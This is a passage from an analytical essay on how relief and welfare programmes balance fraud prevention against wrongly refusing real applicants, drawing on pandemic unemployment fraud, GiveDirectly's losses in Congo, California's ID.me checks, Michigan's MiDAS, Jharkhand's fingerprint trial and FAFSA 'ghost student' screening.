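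People who disagree about how strict to be often disagree about which numbers to put in the rule. Those who favour paying first expect few fakes and think delay does serious harm. *Establishing Emergency Cash Assistance Programs* (Graubard, Zeichner and Robertson, 2020) describes the experience of 36 groups, many of them running relief funds in the first months of the pandemic. Most accepted the applicant's own word, or a reference from someone such as a teacher or religious leader. The groups reported that fraud was extremely rare, and one doubted it was worth worrying about someone getting $500 twice.

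Those reports provide little evidence about a fund with an open web form, because most of the community groups took applications only from people they already worked with and so knew whom they were paying. Groups that did little checking would also have detected few false claims. One group received 30,000 applications after press coverage, more than its spreadsheet could hold, and could not have known from the applicants' word alone how many different people had applied.

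GAO, by contrast, argues that preventing fraud is generally cheaper than what it calls "pay-and-chase", paying claims and then trying to recover the money. The Socure-sponsored report agrees, citing a federal estimate that three pandemic relief programmes paid out about $79 billion in fraud tied to stolen or invalid Social Security numbers. It argues that better analysis could have caught this fraud before payment. It also describes a fraud ring that used AI to create 24,148 synthetic identities and made 35,894 fraudulent applications in about 30 days, too many for a recovery team to pursue one by one.

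Verifying first works only if the check can tell fakes from real people, and some official checks cannot. For GAO's *Patient Protection And Affordable Care Act* (2025), auditors applied for subsidised health insurance as people who did not exist. The federal marketplace approved all four of their applications for 2024 and, according to Axios' *Obamacare exchanges vulnerable to fraud* (2025), 18 of 20 for 2025. GAO warns that results from so small a test cannot be generalised to all enrollees, but a check that performed like this would burden real applicants and stop few fakes. Verifying first also assumes that real people can pass the check and can wait for aid. An experiment with Indian food rations tests that assumption, and the US record of pandemic unemployment fraud tests the case for paying first.

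A third approach is to stop judging need and pay everyone the same amount. Hanna and Olken discuss this as a universal basic income, and observe that the main practical challenge is then to pay each person only once, so deduplication matters as much as ever. If the example fund served a town of 20,000 people, each would receive $50. If each fake cost $20, a check that stopped 60% of them would make faking unprofitable, compared with 96% for grants of $500. However, the 3,000 people in need would receive only $150,000 of the $1,000,000.

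Hanna and Olken's simulations cast doubt on two arguments for universal payments, that judging need is too inaccurate and that it is too expensive. Targeting cost 0.8% of the transfer budget in Indonesia and 1.7% in Peru. In Indonesia, the scheme that scored best on their formula paid only about 19% of the population and missed 58% of the households it was meant to help, yet it did much better than paying everyone. A third argument is that voters will pay more for a programme that includes them. Hanna and Olken treated the budget as fixed, but noted that universal payments would look more attractive if they drew in more money.

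A fund can also enrol people quickly and verify them before it pays. GiveDirectly's *2025 Risk & Ethics Report* (2026) describes a programme in Malawi that cut enrolment meetings with recipients from two to one. By August, 9.8% of the people enrolled but not yet paid were impostors, GiveDirectly's word for people who sign up without being eligible. Extra checks reduced that to 0.8%. Many of these impostors were presumably real people using their own names, so the figures are more useful as evidence for a second check than as an estimate of how many fabricated identities to expect.

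### What GiveDirectly recovered in Congo

The case for paying first is much weaker if the fund cannot get its money back. In 2022 GiveDirectly was sending cash to families in South Kivu, in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, through mobile money accounts tied to SIM cards. Recipients normally register their SIM cards with an independent agent, but GiveDirectly's *Fraud in D.R.C* (2023) explains that the charity let its own staff register the cards to spare recipients a journey it considered dangerous. Some staff registered cards in recipients' names, kept those cards and put different ones in the recipients' phones. From late August, the payments went to accounts that were in recipients' names but controlled by the thieves.

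Stricter checks on applicants would not have prevented this, because the families were real and eligible, and the thieves in effect stole their identities after enrolment. GiveDirectly had a separate audit team and a call centre, but the conspirators had recruited people in both and suppressed complaints. They also chose the most remote villages, where families were least likely to complain. In January 2023, newly hired auditors noticed signs of fraud in another programme, which had not yet paid anyone. Payment records from the phone company then confirmed the thefts in South Kivu.

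The thieves took just under $1.2 million and diverted payments from about 1,900 families. GiveDirectly recovered $11,500, or about 1%. At that rate, a fund that pays $500 to a fake loses $495. Legal action may deter other thieves, but a fund should not count on getting its money back.

GiveDirectly promised to repay the families from other money, but it also suspended all payments, including those to some 3,300 families whose money had not been stolen. It began restarting payments in February 2024 and expected to reach all 5,191 families by that December. The African Mirror's *GiveDirectly cash aid fraud led to broken families and mounting debts*, an investigation by The New Humanitarian, drew on interviews with 12 recipients. One mother of six had left her job and borrowed money to start a business, expecting the payments to cover the loan. The lender took her phone and the title to the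 family's land, and her husband left her. Twelve interviews cannot show how common such losses were, but they do show that the harm from a delay can exceed the value of the grant when people have already made plans around it.

### Auditing the people the fund paid

To set its cut-off, a fund needs to know how often it makes each error. For wrongful payments, it can thoroughly investigate a random sample of its payments. If 1% of payments had gone to fakes, the chance of finding none in a sample of 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A fund that audits 300 payments and finds no fakes can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%.

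If auditors recognise every fake they examine, finding none among 300 claimants means the fraud rate is probably below 1%. If they recognise only one in five, the limit rises to about 5%, and if they recognise one in fifty, to about 50%. In the worked example, 300 of the 3,150 claimants who pass the check are fake, or 9.5%. If the auditors rely on the same document scans that the fakes used to pass the check, they could examine all 3,150 and report no fraud.

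Swets and colleagues warn against this mistake in medicine. If doctors use a scan to help decide whether a patient has a disease, they cannot use that diagnosis to measure the scan's accuracy, because they would be scoring the scan against itself. Auditors therefore need evidence that the original check did not use, such as a home visit or a call to a phone number they found themselves. In Congo, the independent evidence came from new staff and the phone company.

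Even independent evidence may reveal only one kind of fake. GAO compared recipients of the health-insurance subsidy with official death records and found over 58,000 dead people, about 0.4% of recipients in 2023. Of these, 7,000 had died before they enrolled. That method cannot find stolen identities of living people or invented people like those in GAO's own test, because neither group has death records.

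Published loss rates have the same limitation. GiveDirectly's *$241,633 was lost to fraud this year* (2021) put the year's losses at 0.23% of the money delivered, about what the charity expected. For 2025, GiveDirectly reported known losses of 0.27%, after its auditors opened 22,038 cases and staff followed up with 17.3% of recipients. That is unusually thorough, but the charity compares its known losses with a 5% benchmark from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, which is an estimate of all fraud, including undetected fraud.

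A fund can test its check by submitting fakes of its own, as GAO did. Because it knows how many it sent, the share that passes directly measures how often the check misses fakes like these. If staff make the fakes with outdated tools, the check will look better than it is.

### Finding the people the fund turned away

To measure wrongful refusals, the fund needs a second random sample, drawn from the claimants it refused. In the worked example it refuses 2,700 fakes and 150 real people, so a sample of 300 would contain about 16 real people. Multiplying that share by the 2,850 refusals gives an estimate close to the true 150. If better fakes lead the fund to refuse 1,240 real people, the same sample would contain about 94, which would show the manager that the cut-off had become too strict. When 47,000 fakes apply, only about 1.5% of refused claimants are real, so the fund needs a much larger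 sample.

Appeals cannot replace this sample, because the people who appeal are those with the time and confidence to do it, and a fraudster with good software can appeal too.

GiveDirectly's auditors confirmed only 29% of suspected impostors in 2025, and only 1.4% in Uganda. A fund that had refused everyone flagged in Uganda would probably have turned away mostly eligible people, although some of the unconfirmed cases may still have been fraud. According to GiveDirectly's summary, *risks we faced delivering cash in 2025* (2026), the charity has become better at telling people who game the system from eligible recipients who are only trying to get their money early.

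Neither sample includes people who gave up before they applied. The fund can count how many people start its form and on which page they stop, but some of those who stop will be fakes. A better test is to show a random half of visitors a form without the document upload. If 1,700 of 2,000 visitors finish that form and 1,500 of 2,000 finish the one with the upload, the upload stops about 200 visitors in every 2,000. The fund can then audit a sample of those who finished each form to estimate how many of the 200 were real.

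A flood-relief fund could find people who never open the form by sending staff to randomly chosen houses in the flooded streets to ask whether the residents have applied and, if not, why.

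## What loose and strict checks did in welfare programmes

In 2020 the US Congress told states to pay a new unemployment benefit based on applicants' own statements. Over the following year the states added identity checks, which stopped many thieves but also blocked many real claimants. Official reviews have estimated the extent of both the fraud and the wrongful exclusions.

### Paying on the applicant's word

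The states, which run ordinary US unemployment insurance under federal rules, used to do little to check identity because they relied on asking the claimant's last employer whether the person had worked there and why the job ended. Employers had a reason to answer carefully, since their payroll tax rises when former staff draw benefits. A thief therefore needed a cooperative or fictitious employer as well as a stolen name. *Pandemic Unemployment Fraud in Context* (Weidinger and Simon, 2024) reports that the category that included fraud made up less than 3% of improper payments in the two years before the pandemic.

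The CARES Act of March 2020 created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) without that safeguard. PUA covered freelancers, gig workers and others the ordinary system leaves out, many of whom had no employer for the state to check with. The law let applicants certify their own work history and eligibility. GAO's *Pandemic Unemployment Assistance* reports that for the first nine months, states approved and paid claims on the basis of that declaration. Congress did not require proof of past work, or procedures for verifying identity, until December 2020.

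The payments were also large. PUA paid an average of $232 a week, and until the end of July 2020 Congress added $600 a week to every unemployment benefit. States needed time to set up the programme and then paid the accumulated weeks in a lump sum, according to written testimony to Congress (Evermore and Valle Gutierrez, 2023). A fake approved at the end of June 2020 and backdated thirteen weeks would have collected about $10,800, more than twenty times a grant from the example fund. If each fake cost $20 to make, a check would have had to stop 99.8% of them to make the fraud unprofitable.

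Fraudsters also had 53 different state and territorial systems to try, so a gang that one state blocked could move on to the next. The systems were overloaded, which made fraud easier. Weekly claims reached 33 million in June 2020, against a previous record of 12 million, and the states had entered the pandemic with their lowest administrative funding in at least 30 years.

### The checks that states lacked

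Several useful checks require no action from the applicant. A state can compare Social Security numbers with federal records, or look for many claims that use the same bank account. GAO asked the states which checks they had used for PUA and when, and 47 states and the District of Columbia replied.

| Check | April 2020 | June 2020 | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-issued identity document | 35% | 58% | 85% |
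| Outside identity-verification service | 19% | 29% | 79% |
| Social Security number against federal records | 52% | 67% | 75% |
| Internet address of the applicant | 48% | 69% | 88% |
| Data analysis across claims | 44% | 58% | 92% |

The figures probably make the states' checks look more thorough than they were. The states were recalling events three years later, and GAO did not verify their answers or ask whether they ran each check on every claim.

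The gaps let through some crude Sybil attacks. GAO examined a sample of payments and found one email address linked to more than 2,000 other payments. California accepted more than 1,700 claims from a single address, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Two audits tell the tale*. The Los Angeles Times' *California failed to heed warnings of unemployment benefit fraud for months* (2021) reported that the state also paid $810 million in the names of prison inmates because it did not compare claimants with lists of prisoners until months after discovering the first case.

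Checking applicants against a prison list hardly affects honest ones, apart from the few whose details someone has recorded wrongly. California saved little time by skipping this check. A state could therefore have prevented some of the theft without paying people much more slowly or turning away more real claimants.

Some states also applied new checks only to new applications. A fake claimant approved in May 2020 could therefore keep collecting payments as long as it certified its eligibility every week.

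Evermore and Valle Gutierrez describe how the thieves adapted. At first they applied in the names of people whose details had leaked in large data breaches. When states asked for more evidence, the thieves set up false employers to confirm their claims. When states learned to detect those employers, the thieves sent text messages that tricked real claimants into revealing their login details, then changed the bank account on the claim. This last method resembles the theft from GiveDirectly in Congo, because the claimant is real and eligible and has already passed every check.

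### How much the thieves took

Estimates of the loss vary more than twentyfold, mainly because they count different things.

| Amount | Whose figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $5.3 billion | States, by March 2023 | Overpayments the states identified as fraudulent |
| $45.6 billion | Labor Department's Inspector General | Payments in four high-risk groups, including claims in the names of dead people and prisoners |
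| $60 billion or more | GAO, December 2022 | The fraud rate in ordinary unemployment insurance, applied to all the pandemic programmes |
| $100 billion to $135 billion | GAO, September 2023 | A sample of payments, extended by statistical modelling |

The last figure comes from GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) and equals 11% to 15% of all benefits paid. GAO drew a sample of payments from selected states and matched it against federal databases. It counted a payment to a dead person as fraud, and any other payment only if several warning signs appeared together. Staff reviewed the sampled cases by hand at more than one level. GAO then used a model of claims and economic conditions, among other techniques, to extend the result to all 53 systems, and gave a range to allow for the size and design of the sample.

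The Labor Department objected that GAO's estimate was probably too high. According to The Washington Times (2023), a senior official complained that GAO had extrapolated from a small number of cases and had measured "fraud risk" rather than fraud. GAO replied that it had been cautious and might have missed real fraud.

Sample size is the weaker part of the objection, because GAO's range already allows for sampling error. It is harder to settle how reliably the warning signs indicate fraud. Relatives who share a phone, an address and a bank account could set off several of them, which would make the estimate too high. A thief who used a living person's details and a fresh account for each claim might set off none, which would make it too low. Even the bottom of GAO's range, $100 billion, is about nineteen times the fraud that states had identified. But if the true figure were only half that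 minimum, thieves would still have taken $50 billion.

The estimate also covers people who lied under their own names, so it is not a count of fake claimants. Still, most of the fraud seems to have used stolen identities. The Washington Times reported that criminal groups filed applications in bulk under stolen names, whereas unemployment fraud before the pandemic usually involved individuals falsifying their own details. The losses seem to have been concentrated in PUA, which had no employer to check claims with. California made $10.4 billion in possibly fraudulent payments to people whose identities it had not verified, and the California State Auditor attributed about 92% of that amount to PUA claims.

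The Labor Department found that 35.9% of PUA payments were improper, a figure that is often quoted. But according to RealClearPolicy's *Up To $135 Billion In Pandemic Unemployment Fraud* (2023), nearly half of those, 17.4% of all payments, were for claims that reviewers could not confirm as valid or invalid. Some of these claims were fake, and others came from honest people without the right papers.

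Most of this fraud happened before generative AI tools were widely available. Pandemic Unemployment Assistance expired in September 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the spring of 2020, many states didn't ask claimants to show a document or their face, so thieves there didn't need to fake either.

### What came back, and who was paid

By May 2023 the states had reported recovering $1.2 billion in fraudulent payments, about 1% of GAO's estimate and the same share that GiveDirectly recovered in Congo. In ordinary cases a state can deduct an overpayment from the claimant's later benefits, but it has nobody to bill when the claim used a stolen name. States also had little incentive to pursue the money, because doing so took up staff time and whatever they recovered went back to the federal government, according to Route Fifty's *Pandemic unemployment insurance fraud could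 have cost $135B, says government watchdog* (2023). Republicans in Congress proposed letting states keep 25% of what they recovered.

Many people received help despite these losses. Evermore and Valle Gutierrez count more than 53 million recipients and $870 billion in benefits, though the count presumably includes some stolen identities. They credit the money with a rapid recovery, as unemployment fell from 14.7% in April 2020 to 11.1% in June. Businesses were also reopening in those months, so the benefits cannot account for the whole fall.

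If thieves took as much as 15% of the money, at least 85% was not stolen. We can't judge whether Congress chose well without knowing how many real claimants stricter checks would have refused or delayed in April 2020. Nobody tested this, but California's experience later that year gives some idea.

### What tightening did in California

In the autumn of 2020 California began verifying applicants through ID.me, a private company that compares a selfie with the photograph on an identity document. Applicants its software cannot verify have a video call with the company's staff. The state then had a backlog of 1.6 million claims and wanted both to stop fraud and to speed up payment.

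California's new system for handling unemployment claims worked for most people. LAist (2021), reporting on a state audit, said that the state could now process more than 90% of applications automatically. But in the first six days, tens of thousands of people signed in and did not finish, many of them probably because they could not, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Changes at California’s unemployment agency don’t do enough to address problems* (2020).

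KQED's *Unemployed Californians Pay the Price* (2021) reports the audit's estimate that about 20% of the legitimate applicants who tried to verify their identities in the first two months failed, or roughly 140,000 people. That figure presumably includes failed face matches, missing documents and abandoned sessions. The service was hard to use without a smartphone, and for unemployment benefits it worked only in English and Spanish. ID.me's chief executive said 12% of the people who verified themselves in January 2021, more than 70,000, had needed the video call.

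If the example fund's check failed at the same rate, it would refuse 600 of its 3,000 real applicants. The fund could still fill all 2,000 grants from the remaining 2,400, so the wrongful refusals would not show up in its accounts. The 600 would lose any chance of a grant, and they would probably be poorer on average than the people who passed.

Around New Year 2021, California's unemployment department also reviewed nearly 10 million existing PUA claims and suspended 1.4 million as potentially fraudulent, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2021), which advises the state legislature. The department told about 1.1 million of those claimants to prove who they were. By 18 February, according to Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud*, about 409,000 had done so, 71,000 had given up or been unable to, and 454,000 had never opened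 the email telling them to.

Many of the unopened emails must have gone to fraudsters who had moved on, but some must have gone to real people who had found work, changed address or taken the message for a scam. The Legislative Analyst's Office reported that more than 600,000 workers with legitimate claims had unfrozen their accounts after weeks of missed payments, so at least 55% of the claims in question were real. Even if all the rest were fake, the freeze stopped at most five fake claims for every six real ones. Under the cut-off rule, the freeze was worthwhile only if interrupting a real person's benefits did less than about 0.83 times the harm of continuing to pay a fake claim.

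The same person sometimes suffers both errors. KQED interviewed Gregory Collins, a laid-off technology contractor whose benefit card thieves used for more than 50 purchases. The state later froze his claim, and when his payments resumed, they went towards a negative balance of $4,638.23 on the card.

Appeals confirmed that many refusals were wrong. Almost 40% of the appeals filed between July and December 2020 concerned identity documents that had not arrived on time, and the appeals board granted almost 90% of those. People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all refusals was lower than 90%. The successful appeals still mean that the department had wrongly denied more than 30,000 people.

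The California State Auditor (2021) found that the department did not assess whether its fraud-detection tools worked, and warned that ineffective ones could needlessly delay legitimate claimants. The department had also asked its bank to freeze 334,000 debit cards without keeping track of which accounts to unfreeze.

Wrongful refusals were common in California even without identity checks. In 2022 the Legislative Analyst's Office estimated that improper denials kept $500 million to $1 billion a year from eligible workers, according to NSPR (2022). That is about as much each year as the $810 million in benefits in prisoners' names that had caused a scandal. The denials had attracted less attention partly because official figures understated them. The department told legislators that it had disqualified 705,000 claims, but over the same period it had disqualified 3.4 million under one section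 of the law alone.

### Michigan's automated accusations

Michigan's unemployment agency had earlier accused claimants of fraud, whereas California mostly delayed them. From October 2013, the Michigan agency used a system called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to look for claimants who had hidden earnings, and for nearly two years it let the system issue fraud findings without human review.

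One of its methods was to spread a worker's quarterly pay evenly over the quarter. If a woman earned $6,500 in the first ten weeks of a thirteen-week quarter, then lost her job and drew benefits for the last three, this method assigned her $500 in pay for every week, so she appeared to have concealed $1,500 while on benefits. The system then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the claimant had stopped using. If no answer came within ten days, it recorded fraud. The state demanded the money back, plus a penalty of four times the amount, and took it from wages and tax refunds.

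The agency reviewed 22,427 of the findings that the system had made on its own and overturned 93% of them. It also overturned about 44% of the findings it reviewed in which staff had taken some part. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by people it had wrongly accused.

The 93% is the share of accusations that were wrong, not the share of claimants wrongly accused. If fraud is rare enough, nearly all of a check's accusations can be wrong even when it flags few honest people. Michigan's system had a more basic fault. It treated an ordinary pattern of work and job loss as evidence of guilt, and then took a failure to reply as an admission. A relief fund that cancels the claim of everyone who ignores a verification email makes this second mistake, though without the penalties.

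MiDAS dealt with real people under their own names, so its error rate cannot be applied to an identity check. But it shows how long a bad check can stay in use when nobody reviews a sample of its refusals. Evermore and Valle Gutierrez report that reviewers in an unnamed state found a similar problem during the pandemic. The state's existing fraud flags caught only people who had made innocent mistakes and none of the criminal groups. The state replaced the flags and stopped more fraud.

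### Fingerprints for food rations in Jharkhand

Unlike these American cases, a trial in the Indian state of Jharkhand had a control group. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2020) studied what happened when the state required a fingerprint before people could collect subsidised food.

Poor households in Jharkhand buy grain at very low prices from licensed shops. Anyone holding a household's ration card could collect its share until new rules required a household member to scan a fingerprint at the shop. The reader checked the print against Aadhaar, India's national biometric identity system. The state randomly assigned 87 sub-districts to get the readers first and 45 to get them later. About 15 million beneficiaries lived in the trial area. Because the assignment was random, the researchers could attribute later differences between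 the two groups to the readers.

The fingerprint requirement alone did not reduce leakage, the gap between the grain the government sends out and the grain households receive. It made collecting food take slightly more time and trouble for the average household. Households that had not previously registered an Aadhaar number lost 10% of their benefits.

The fingerprint readers failed to cut leakage because most of the theft came from shopkeepers giving real customers less than their due, and few customers were invented. A fingerprint shows who came to the counter, but not how much grain they took away. The state had guarded against a rare error, and in doing so it harmed people without a registered identity.

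The readers also recorded sales, and in 2017 the state began using these records to work out how much grain each shop should still have in stock. It then reduced the next delivery by that amount. Leakage fell substantially, but so did the amount that households received, because shopkeepers who had already sold the missing grain elsewhere passed part of the shortfall on to their customers. The evidence for this second stage is weaker than for the first, because the state did not assign the new policy at random and other things could have changed at the same time.

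A fund that pays through local partners can effectively punish missing money by cutting a partner's allocation, but the partner decides who goes short. The timing of such cuts therefore matters. Jharkhand could have written off the old discrepancies and held shops responsible only for grain delivered after a fixed date, which would have kept the incentive without leaving customers short.

### The records in 2025 and 2026

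California now describes its pandemic response as a success. The California Employment Development Department's 2026 account, *Strengthening Security and Access with Smarter Identity Verification*, lists 670 convictions, nearly $6 billion recovered and $125 billion in identity fraud blocked. If California's losses reached the $31 billion that state officials said in early 2021 was possible, the state has recovered about a fifth of them, far more than the 1% that states had recovered nationally by 2023. The department still uses ID.me, and says that people now make the final decisions.

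The $125 billion is much less informative. A total of blocked fraud normally adds up what every rejected application would have been paid, so a thief who applies fifty times is counted fifty times. It also includes real people whom the check wrongly stopped and who never came back. When ID.me was estimating that it had prevented $240 billion of fraud across the country, Evermore and Valle Gutierrez called such totals guesses at best.

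US food benefits are moving towards stricter checks because high error rates will cost states money. The Department of Agriculture put the payment error rate for the 2024 fiscal year at 10.93%, which includes both overpayments and underpayments and consists largely of mistakes by households and agencies. Under a law that Congress passed in 2025, states with an error rate of 6% or more must pay up to 15% of the cost of benefits from the 2028 fiscal year. A state that distributes $1 billion a year could save $150 million by cutting its rate from 10% to just under 6%.

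Like the estimates of improper payments, this rate doesn't count eligible people whom the state turns away. States can therefore reduce their bill either by correcting mistakes or by making it harder to qualify, and the second may be cheaper. Michigan and California made their worst errors while under pressure to look tough on fraud, and the new law adds financial pressure.

### Applying the record to AI-made claimants

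These cases are a better guide to how a check affects real people than to how many fakes it will stop. Even with generative AI, people will still fail a face match because their phone is old, or miss a deadline because an email went to the wrong folder. A new system's failure rate could be higher than California's 20%, since companies that tighten their software against face-swapping will probably also reject more genuine faces.

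The detection rates have gone out of date much faster. Many of the thieves in 2020 reused email addresses and internet connections, and a state that looked for repeats would have caught them, but Socure's data suggested that such reuse is declining. Checking names against a prison list or a register of deaths still works as well as it did, because AI cannot change whether the person whose name was stolen is in prison or dead. However, this only catches thieves who use the names of prisoners or dead people, and those who know about the check will use the names of people who are alive and free.

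The old practice of asking the employer to confirm a claim may remain more reliable. Thieves invented employers without AI during the pandemic, and with AI they could now add convincing websites and payslips. But a history of paying payroll tax is hard to fabricate on short notice, because it has to be in the state's own records.

Jharkhand's fingerprint readers required somebody to come to the shop, which an AI-made claimant cannot do. The trial could not measure how many fakes this requirement keeps out, because so few customers were fake. In a programme with many fake claimants, the same readers might have cut losses a great deal, so there would have been some benefit to set against the 10% loss to unregistered households.

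The checks that US states neglected in 2020, and that would have burdened honest applicants least, mostly relied on government records. A private relief fund usually has no access to prison lists, wage records or Social Security files. It can refuse to pay many claims into one bank account, but it has to ask applicants for most other evidence.

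## Checking identities in stages, as US student aid now does

The US Department of Education can check government records that a private relief fund cannot, yet thieves still take student aid from it on a large scale. Applicants for federal college grants or loans must first create an account. The department sends their details to the Social Security Administration, which checks that they match a living person. Like any such lookup, this misses stolen identities. Since April 2026 the department has also used software to screen every application, and it asks only suspicious applicants for more proof.

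### How a ghost student gets paid

Investigators call the fake applicants "ghost students". According to *Inside the growing student loan fraud scam* (Blake, 2026), a thief starts with a real American's name, Social Security number, birth date, address and high school, sometimes bought on the dark web. The thief uses these details to open a student-aid account, file the Free Application for Federal Student Aid (FAFSA) and apply to a college. Community colleges with open enrolment are the usual targets because they admit almost anyone. Software can submit an application within seconds, while a person might have needed 20 to 30 minutes.

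The ghost student then has to look like a real one until the money arrives. A 2025 Associated Press story, quoted on Slashdot, described chatbots that join online classes and stay just long enough to collect the aid. Prosecutors allege that some gangs kept ghost students enrolled for several semesters by handing in coursework for them, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026).

The government sends the aid to the college, which deducts tuition and fees and pays the rest to the student for living costs. Thieves want this refund, which is largest where tuition is low. One defendant in Virginia allegedly received about $1.44 million through more than 700 refunds, or roughly $2,000 each, four times the example fund's grant. Fakes that cost $20 each to make would pay for themselves if one in a hundred collected a single refund.

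AI mostly contributes labour to student aid fraud. It can fill in forms, answer emails and write essays, but the identities are mostly stolen. When the U.S. Department of Education ordered nationwide identity checks in June 2025, it cited the rate of fraud "through stolen identities". It is hard to establish how much of the work AI does. The official who runs the FAFSA blames AI-driven international fraud rings, but allAfrica's account of the first federal charges describes stolen identities and borrowed bank accounts without mentioning AI.

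### What investigators have counted

California's community colleges identified 31.4% of the admission applications they received in 2024 as fraudulent. Blake takes this figure from ABC News, and Good Morning America traces it to the college system. The resulting losses were about $10 million in federal money and $3 million in state money, much less than the percentage might suggest.

In November 2026 an FBI official said that the bureau knew of 830,000 fraudulent student-aid accounts, which had taken more than $130 million, according to ABC News' *'It's appalling': Feds ramp up investigations of 'ghost student' fraud* (2026). A few weeks earlier, the Justice Department had more carefully described 830,840 "potentially fraudulent" accounts associated with nearly $130 million. That averages about $156 per account. If each successful fraud collected one refund of $2,000, about 65,000 accounts,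 or one in thirteen, would explain the whole sum. Most of the others presumably collected nothing, and some may belong to real students, who would be affected if the accounts were disabled, as investigators recommended.

Prosecutors brought the first charges on 29 October 2026, accusing five people in Nebraska, Virginia and New Jersey of working with foreign nationals to take a combined $2.9 million, according to ABC News' *Feds charge 5 people as part of alleged sprawling 'ghost students' probe* (2026). The Justice Department also seized more than $750,000 in cryptocurrency linked to a network of Kenyan nationals. On 5 December Townhall reported that Kenya had arrested five people over an alleged $1.8 million fraud.

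The Nebraska defendant, who has pleaded not guilty, allegedly kept 30% of the proceeds and sent the rest to Kenya. Prosecutors say the thefts began in November 2025, several months after the nationwide identity checks started. His roommate, whom he had allegedly tried to recruit, reported him.

*'Ghost students' are stealing millions in student aid*, in The Week, reported that the Education Department's inspector general had uncovered more than $350 million in fraud over five years, but that figure covers only known cases. Aaron Lemon-Strauss, who directs the FAFSA, put the cost to federal taxpayers at $1 billion a year.

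### Four levels of suspicion

Lemon-Strauss explained the new system on *OTC Inside the Beltway*, a podcast from NASFAA, the association of college financial-aid staff. Under the old system, the department flagged some applicants and left colleges to work out whether they were real. He thought a typical aid office had little hope of doing this well against organised gangs. In a pilot in late 2025, the department flagged a couple of hundred thousand forms and used the colleges' findings to improve its software.

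Federal Student Aid, the department's office for grants and loans, began the screening on 26 April 2026. The software scores applicants as they fill in the form and places each in one of four tiers, which the office's *FAFSA Real-Time Fraud Detection* (2026) describes.

| Tier | What the applicant must do | What happens to the form |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Nothing more | The office processes it normally |
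| Moderate risk | Nothing more | The office processes it and warns the college, which may check further |
| High risk | Show a government identity document and take a live picture on a phone or tablet | The office processes it if the check succeeds, and otherwise rejects it with code 74 |
| Highest risk | Contact the college, since there is no online check | The office rejects it with code 75 |

A college can reverse either kind of rejection. Its staff confirm the student's identity, in person or by video call, and enter an override. The office then processes the form and sends the new record to every college listed on the form. The other colleges may rely on that decision or run their own check. Relying on it saves honest students from repeating the process, but makes it easier for a thief who fools one careless college to fool the others.

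The office refuses the camera check to applicants in the highest tier, the people who most need to prove who they are. Lemon-Strauss's reason was that anyone in that tier who passed would most likely have beaten the check. Suppose that only one in 1,000 people in that tier is real, and that the check passes 90% of real people and 2% of fakes. About 20 fakes would pass for every real person, so the office would still refuse everyone who passed. In a tier where one applicant in ten is real, the same check would pass 90 real people and 18 fakes out of every 1,000 applicants, so a pass would be good evidence that an applicant is real.

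That reasoning depends on the software being right about the one in 1,000. Lemon-Strauss accepted that the model might have missed some population. If it wrongly put a group of real students in the highest tier, the office would have no camera results to show the mistake and would learn of it only from the colleges' overrides. The office could send a random sample of the tier through the camera check, then check those who passed in person. It already plans to do something similar elsewhere by keeping a small number of routine verifications as a statistical baseline, which its data scientists insisted on.

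### What a first screen saves

Checking in stages helps because most real people never face the heavier check. Suppose the example fund receives 3,000 real and 3,000 fake applications, and has a camera check that stops 95% of fakes but also 20% of real people, the failure rate that auditors estimated in California. If everybody takes the camera check, the fund refuses 600 real people and lets 150 fakes through. If software first flags 95% of the fakes and 5% of the real people, and only those applicants take the camera check, the fund refuses 30 real people and lets about 290 fakes through.

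The drawback is that the price of an identity that passes roughly halves, which will attract more fakes. The tradeoff looks better for student aid than for the example fund, because wrongly refusing a student doesn't free up a grant for anyone else.

### Where real students get stuck

Lemon-Strauss expected few real students to see the camera check. He thought that if a couple of hundred people filled in the form together in a school gym, most likely none of them would see it. Real students who do see it can fail for ordinary reasons. They can't use a laptop camera, although they may borrow anyone's phone. A school identity card does not count, which is a problem for teenagers who have neither a driving licence nor a passport. The session allows only a short time to fetch a document and cannot be paused, so a student whose passport is at home has to decline the check and submit a form that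 the office will reject. Students with no acceptable document need another route, such as someone who can vouch for them.

Federal Student Aid confirmed in *Real-Time FAFSA Fraud Detection and Identity Confirmation* (2026) that prisoners are not exempt from this requirement and may use the camera check if they have a mobile device and an acceptable document. Few are likely to have both, so most of their forms will stay rejected until the college steps in. Those were the rules in July 2026, and the department has since issued newer answers, which NASFAA's *ED Publishes FAQ Detailing Two Distinct Identity Confirmation Processes* covers.

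A rejected student has to ask for help. Colleges have no duty to contact people with fraud rejections, and Lemon-Strauss said that in their place he would not. If an admitted or enrolled student asks for help, the college must check their identity and, if satisfied, process the aid. It has no such duty to someone it has not admitted. A first-generation student who reads that the government has "detected fraudulent activity" on their form may give up. Someone who closes the page at the camera request never submits a form.

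Applicants who filed before the launch could not use the camera. The office ran its software over their forms too, and by 14 May 2026 it had selected about 300,000 for colleges to verify. Some of those colleges were about to start paying summer aid, so a real student in the group may have had to wait for a busy college office to clear the form.

Software faults add to the delays, since any student they wrongly flag must wait for a correction. NASFAA's *ED Reprocesses FAFSA Transactions Due to Fraud Evaluation Issue* reported that the department had to reprocess some forms because of a screening problem. NASFAA's *ED Announces ISIR Reprocessing Related to FAFSA Fraud Detection Process* covers a later round of reprocessing (an ISIR is the record that colleges receive).

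In California, fraud checks can delay real students before they reach the aid stage. The Foothill–De Anza district received roughly 26,000 applications and put 10,000 on hold for possible fraud before term started, according to Fox News' *University dean exposes the 'big scandal' in education today*. A real student among the 10,000 could not enrol until staff lifted the hold, and colleges pay aid only to enrolled students. Fake students who get in also cause delays by filling online classes that real students need to graduate.

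### An error rate nobody has published

The department does not appear to have published a false-positive rate, either as the share of real applicants it rejects or as the share of its rejections that are wrong. According to Carrasco, in *ED Hosts Summit Focused on Combatting Fraud in Student Aid Programs*, under secretary Nicholas Kent said in July 2026 that the screening had rejected over 53,000 fraudulent applications and saved more than $212 million, or about $4,000 an application. The total seems to count every rejected applicant as a fraudster who would otherwise have been paid, a weakness it shares with California's figure for blocked unemployment fraud.

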